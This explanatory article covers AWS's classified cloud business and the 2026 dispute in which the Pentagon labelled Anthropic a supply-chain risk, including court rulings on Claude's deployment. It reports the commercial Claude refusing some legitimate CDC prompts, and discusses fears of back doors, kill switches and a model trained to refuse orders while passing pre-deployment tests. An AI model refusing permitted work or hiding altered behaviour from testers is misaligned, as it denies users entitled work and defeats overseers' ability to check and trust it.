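By mid-2026 there was still little public evidence of what Amazon had built. Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, told an audience in Washington on June 30 that the company was investing the money, but he described the 1.3 gigawatts as a "goal." Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, which reported his speech, listed no completed sites. Amazon has reason not to disclose the locations of classified data centers, so the lack of announcements doesn't prove that construction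 is behind schedule.

### Credits for work that hasn't moved

At the same event, AWS offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030. An agency that moves a suitable system to AWS through C2E receives credits based on the value of the work it moved. Levy said a similar offer to agencies across the federal government in 2025 had attracted new customers and persuaded existing ones to move faster.

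Amazon says the credits will help agencies avoid the cost of buying hardware and running their own buildings. Amazon is aiming the program at systems that agencies still run on their own premises, 12 years after AWS opened its first Top Secret region, though some of the work outside AWS may be in rival clouds. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said his agency would take part.

Amazon also promises relief from "rigid vendor lock-in," meaning dependence on an existing supplier's products. Moving to AWS could replace one dependence with another, particularly if an agency rebuilds its software around services that only AWS provides. The credits lower the cost of moving to AWS but don't reduce the cost of switching to another supplier later. They may still be a good deal for an agency with old equipment to replace.

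### Contractors and the nuclear weapons agency

AWS also began selling Secret cloud services directly to defense contractors on June 30, 2026. Before then, contractors that handled classified information in their own systems generally had to build and maintain the computers themselves. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry lets them rent computers in an environment that AWS keeps physically and logically separate. The service has provisional approval at Impact Level 6.

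The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' classified facilities, applies the same compliance framework to the service as to contractors' own computer systems. Amazon says AWS will guide customers through the agency's approval process and help them set up private connections from their existing secure facilities. Research institutions that handle classified work can also use the service.

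Northrop Grumman, which makes aircraft and missile systems, was the first contractor to put classified work on the service. It is available in Secret-East. AWS is offering contractors and research centers up to $20 million in credits over three years, and is offering the intelligence agencies 50 times as much.

The same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced that it had set up a cloud with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data. "Restricted Data" is a separate legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them, so ordinary approval for Secret data is not enough. NNSA (2026) called this the first cloud approved to process such data across its whole organization.

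Designers and production staff at NNSA's laboratories and factories around the country will be able to use the same engineering tools, run simulations and analyze data without each site maintaining a separate system. The agency also plans to use the cloud for its part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research. In its announcement, NNSA didn't give a cost or say whether the new cloud runs inside one of AWS's existing Secret regions.

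## Claude and other AI models in the classified regions, 2024 to 2026

### How a model runs behind an air gap

Claude is a large language model, a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. Its abilities depend on its weights, a huge set of numbers that its maker, Anthropic, sets by training it on enormous amounts of text. To answer a request, a server converts the words into numbers, runs calculations on them with the weights, and converts the result back into words. This doesn't change the weights or require anything from Anthropic, so a copy of Claude can run in a sealed data center if the servers there have enough specialized chips.

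The best public description of how Claude reaches the classified regions is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic delivers a finished version of the model. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test its security and evaluate its behavior by sending it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

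Once installed, the model stays as it is. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which goes through the same testing before it replaces the old one.

Customers in AWS's Top Secret regions can use a model through Amazon Bedrock without running the servers themselves. A customer's application sends a request to Bedrock, AWS's machines run the model, and the answer comes back without leaving the classified environment. In *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AWS promises not to retain customers' questions and data, use them to improve the models, or share them with the models' makers. Anthropic therefore can't learn about a bad answer unless a customer reports it to the company.

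A fixed model also contains no information from this morning's intelligence reports. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A second, smaller model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the documents with the closest numbers and adds them to the request. Claude can then use classified files that Anthropic never had. The agency must still ensure that the search returns only documents the user is allowed to see.

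### Two ways in

Claude first reached the classified regions through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that agencies could use Claude within Palantir's AI platform, which ran on AWS in an environment approved for data up to Secret (Impact Level 6). Palantir's software could combine an agency's data with Claude's answers in tools that analysts already used. The Pentagon used Claude through partners like Palantir, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

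The other route opened in January 2025, when AWS made Bedrock available in its Top Secret cloud. Customers could choose an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Amazon's Titan Text Embeddings v2, which prepares documents for retrieval. Anthropic had released that version of Claude to the public about three months earlier, in October 2024.

The first release of Bedrock had a console for trying out prompts and a tool for filtering requests and answers. AWS was still working on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and on a ready-made retrieval system, so customers who wanted to search their own files with Claude had to build the retrieval software themselves. AWS suggested using Claude to draft intelligence reports, write code and search mission databases, but these suggestions aren't evidence of how agencies used it.

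### Claude Gov and what the agencies did with it

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor requests for harm and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything or change the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

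The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon's suppliers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. As the California court noted, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

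In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows why a separate government version was useful. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

Claude's best-documented classified use was helping to sort and analyze intelligence in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military data. Claude may also have played a part in the operation of January 3, 2026, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to a court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. The public court record doesn't explain what Claude did in the operation.

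Until 2026 the Pentagon appeared satisfied with Anthropic. Its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### "Any lawful use"

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

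On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

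The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3 under two laws, but the negotiations continued. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the letter announcing the designation that day but did not get the underlying determination until March 19.

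On March 5 or 6 (accounts of the two court rulings differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, which put the deadline at the start of September.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data, and that it could contain back doors. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that the company had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its two bans.

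Anthropic denied having any back door or remote "kill switch." It submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the government offered nothing to rebut this in California. A model with fixed weights does not drift by itself. As for the phone call, an officer who ignored the ban would have broken a contract, but Anthropic's withholding permission would not have stopped Claude from working.

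Michael worried about military operations partly because an Anthropic executive had commented to a contractor about Claude's use in one of them. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

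| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early order | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Declined to block it on April 8 |
| Ruling | Set it aside on August 27 | Upheld it, 2 to 1, on September 25 |

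### California: no access, no sabotage

Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back-door access to a deployed model. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect). It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic and that the company might secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it.

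That is a more plausible danger than a kill switch, because Anthropic controls the training. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss such a change. Still, testers can try only a sample of possible requests, so a model might pass every test and then refuse an unusual order months later. The Pentagon would have the same problem with any other company's model.

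Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that the designation did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

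A week later Michael insisted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right, because the second designation was still in force.

### The D.C. Circuit: the next version matters

At a hearing in May, appeals court Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both voted in the Pentagon's favor in September.

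Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. He accepted that Anthropic meant well but read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He did not consider the lack of a kill switch decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

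Katsas was right that the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for new versions. A military that kept the same model for years would fall far behind because AI improves quickly. The CDC incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work without anyone sabotaging it. But someone has to install each new version across the air gap. If the Pentagon finds a fault in testing, it can keep using the old version while it looks for another supplier. The danger Katsas described arises only if the tests miss the fault, and replacing Anthropic with another company doesn't remove that danger.

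The majority answered that Anthropic had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. A company that won't permit a use in its contract may be more likely to train its model to refuse that use. The majority also relied on Anthropic's refusal when it rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract and not Anthropic's views on AI regulation. In California, however, the government had said it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation just by signing.

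Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage." She concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defense secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat. Her reading fits the facts better. The Pentagon could have bought from another company without declaring Anthropic a risk.

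The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but Congress had decided that only the D.C. Circuit could hear challenges under the 2018 act.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until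 the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Taking Claude out

The Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation while it removed Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued in its request for an emergency stay that the department contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Amodei had offered during the negotiations to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

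The department missed its deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Spanish-language version of the report, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), described Claude's role in analyzing intelligence through Maven. A Korean summary of the BBC's report in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

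Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and some had used it to create products they sold to the government. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers replacing Claude presumably had to rewrite and retest the prompts for each application. The replacement models also needed security testing and approval before anyone could use them with classified data.

Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon now wants several, so it can switch when one company falls behind. He said Maven's users liked the newer OpenAI models "a lot better" than Anthropic's and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, and he gave no test results to support these claims.

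### What runs in AWS's regions now

Vincent reports that Maven now uses models from OpenAI and xAI but doesn't identify the cloud that hosts them, so they may or may not run on AWS. The Pentagon has also expanded its work with Google. Google, Microsoft and Oracle can all sell the Pentagon classified computing under JWCC, so the change of models may have moved some work out of AWS's data centers.

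AWS's January 2025 announcement is a poor guide to which models its Top Secret regions offer now. It names only the two available at launch, and AWS said it would add more during 2025. One of the two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old. AWS doesn't publish a catalog of models for its Secret regions, so outsiders can't look up the current ones there either.

The CIA appears to be legally free to use Claude. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld concerns the Defense Department's supply chain, and the CIA is not part of that department. Trump's order did cover the CIA, but Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August. The rulings don't establish whether the CIA still uses Claude in AWS's regions. The California court found only that US intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024.

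Some agencies outside the Pentagon stopped work with Anthropic before Lin's first order. In early March, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which later announced its own classified cloud with AWS, told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models. But Lin cited April press reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity work. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then removing Claude from its systems as a security risk.
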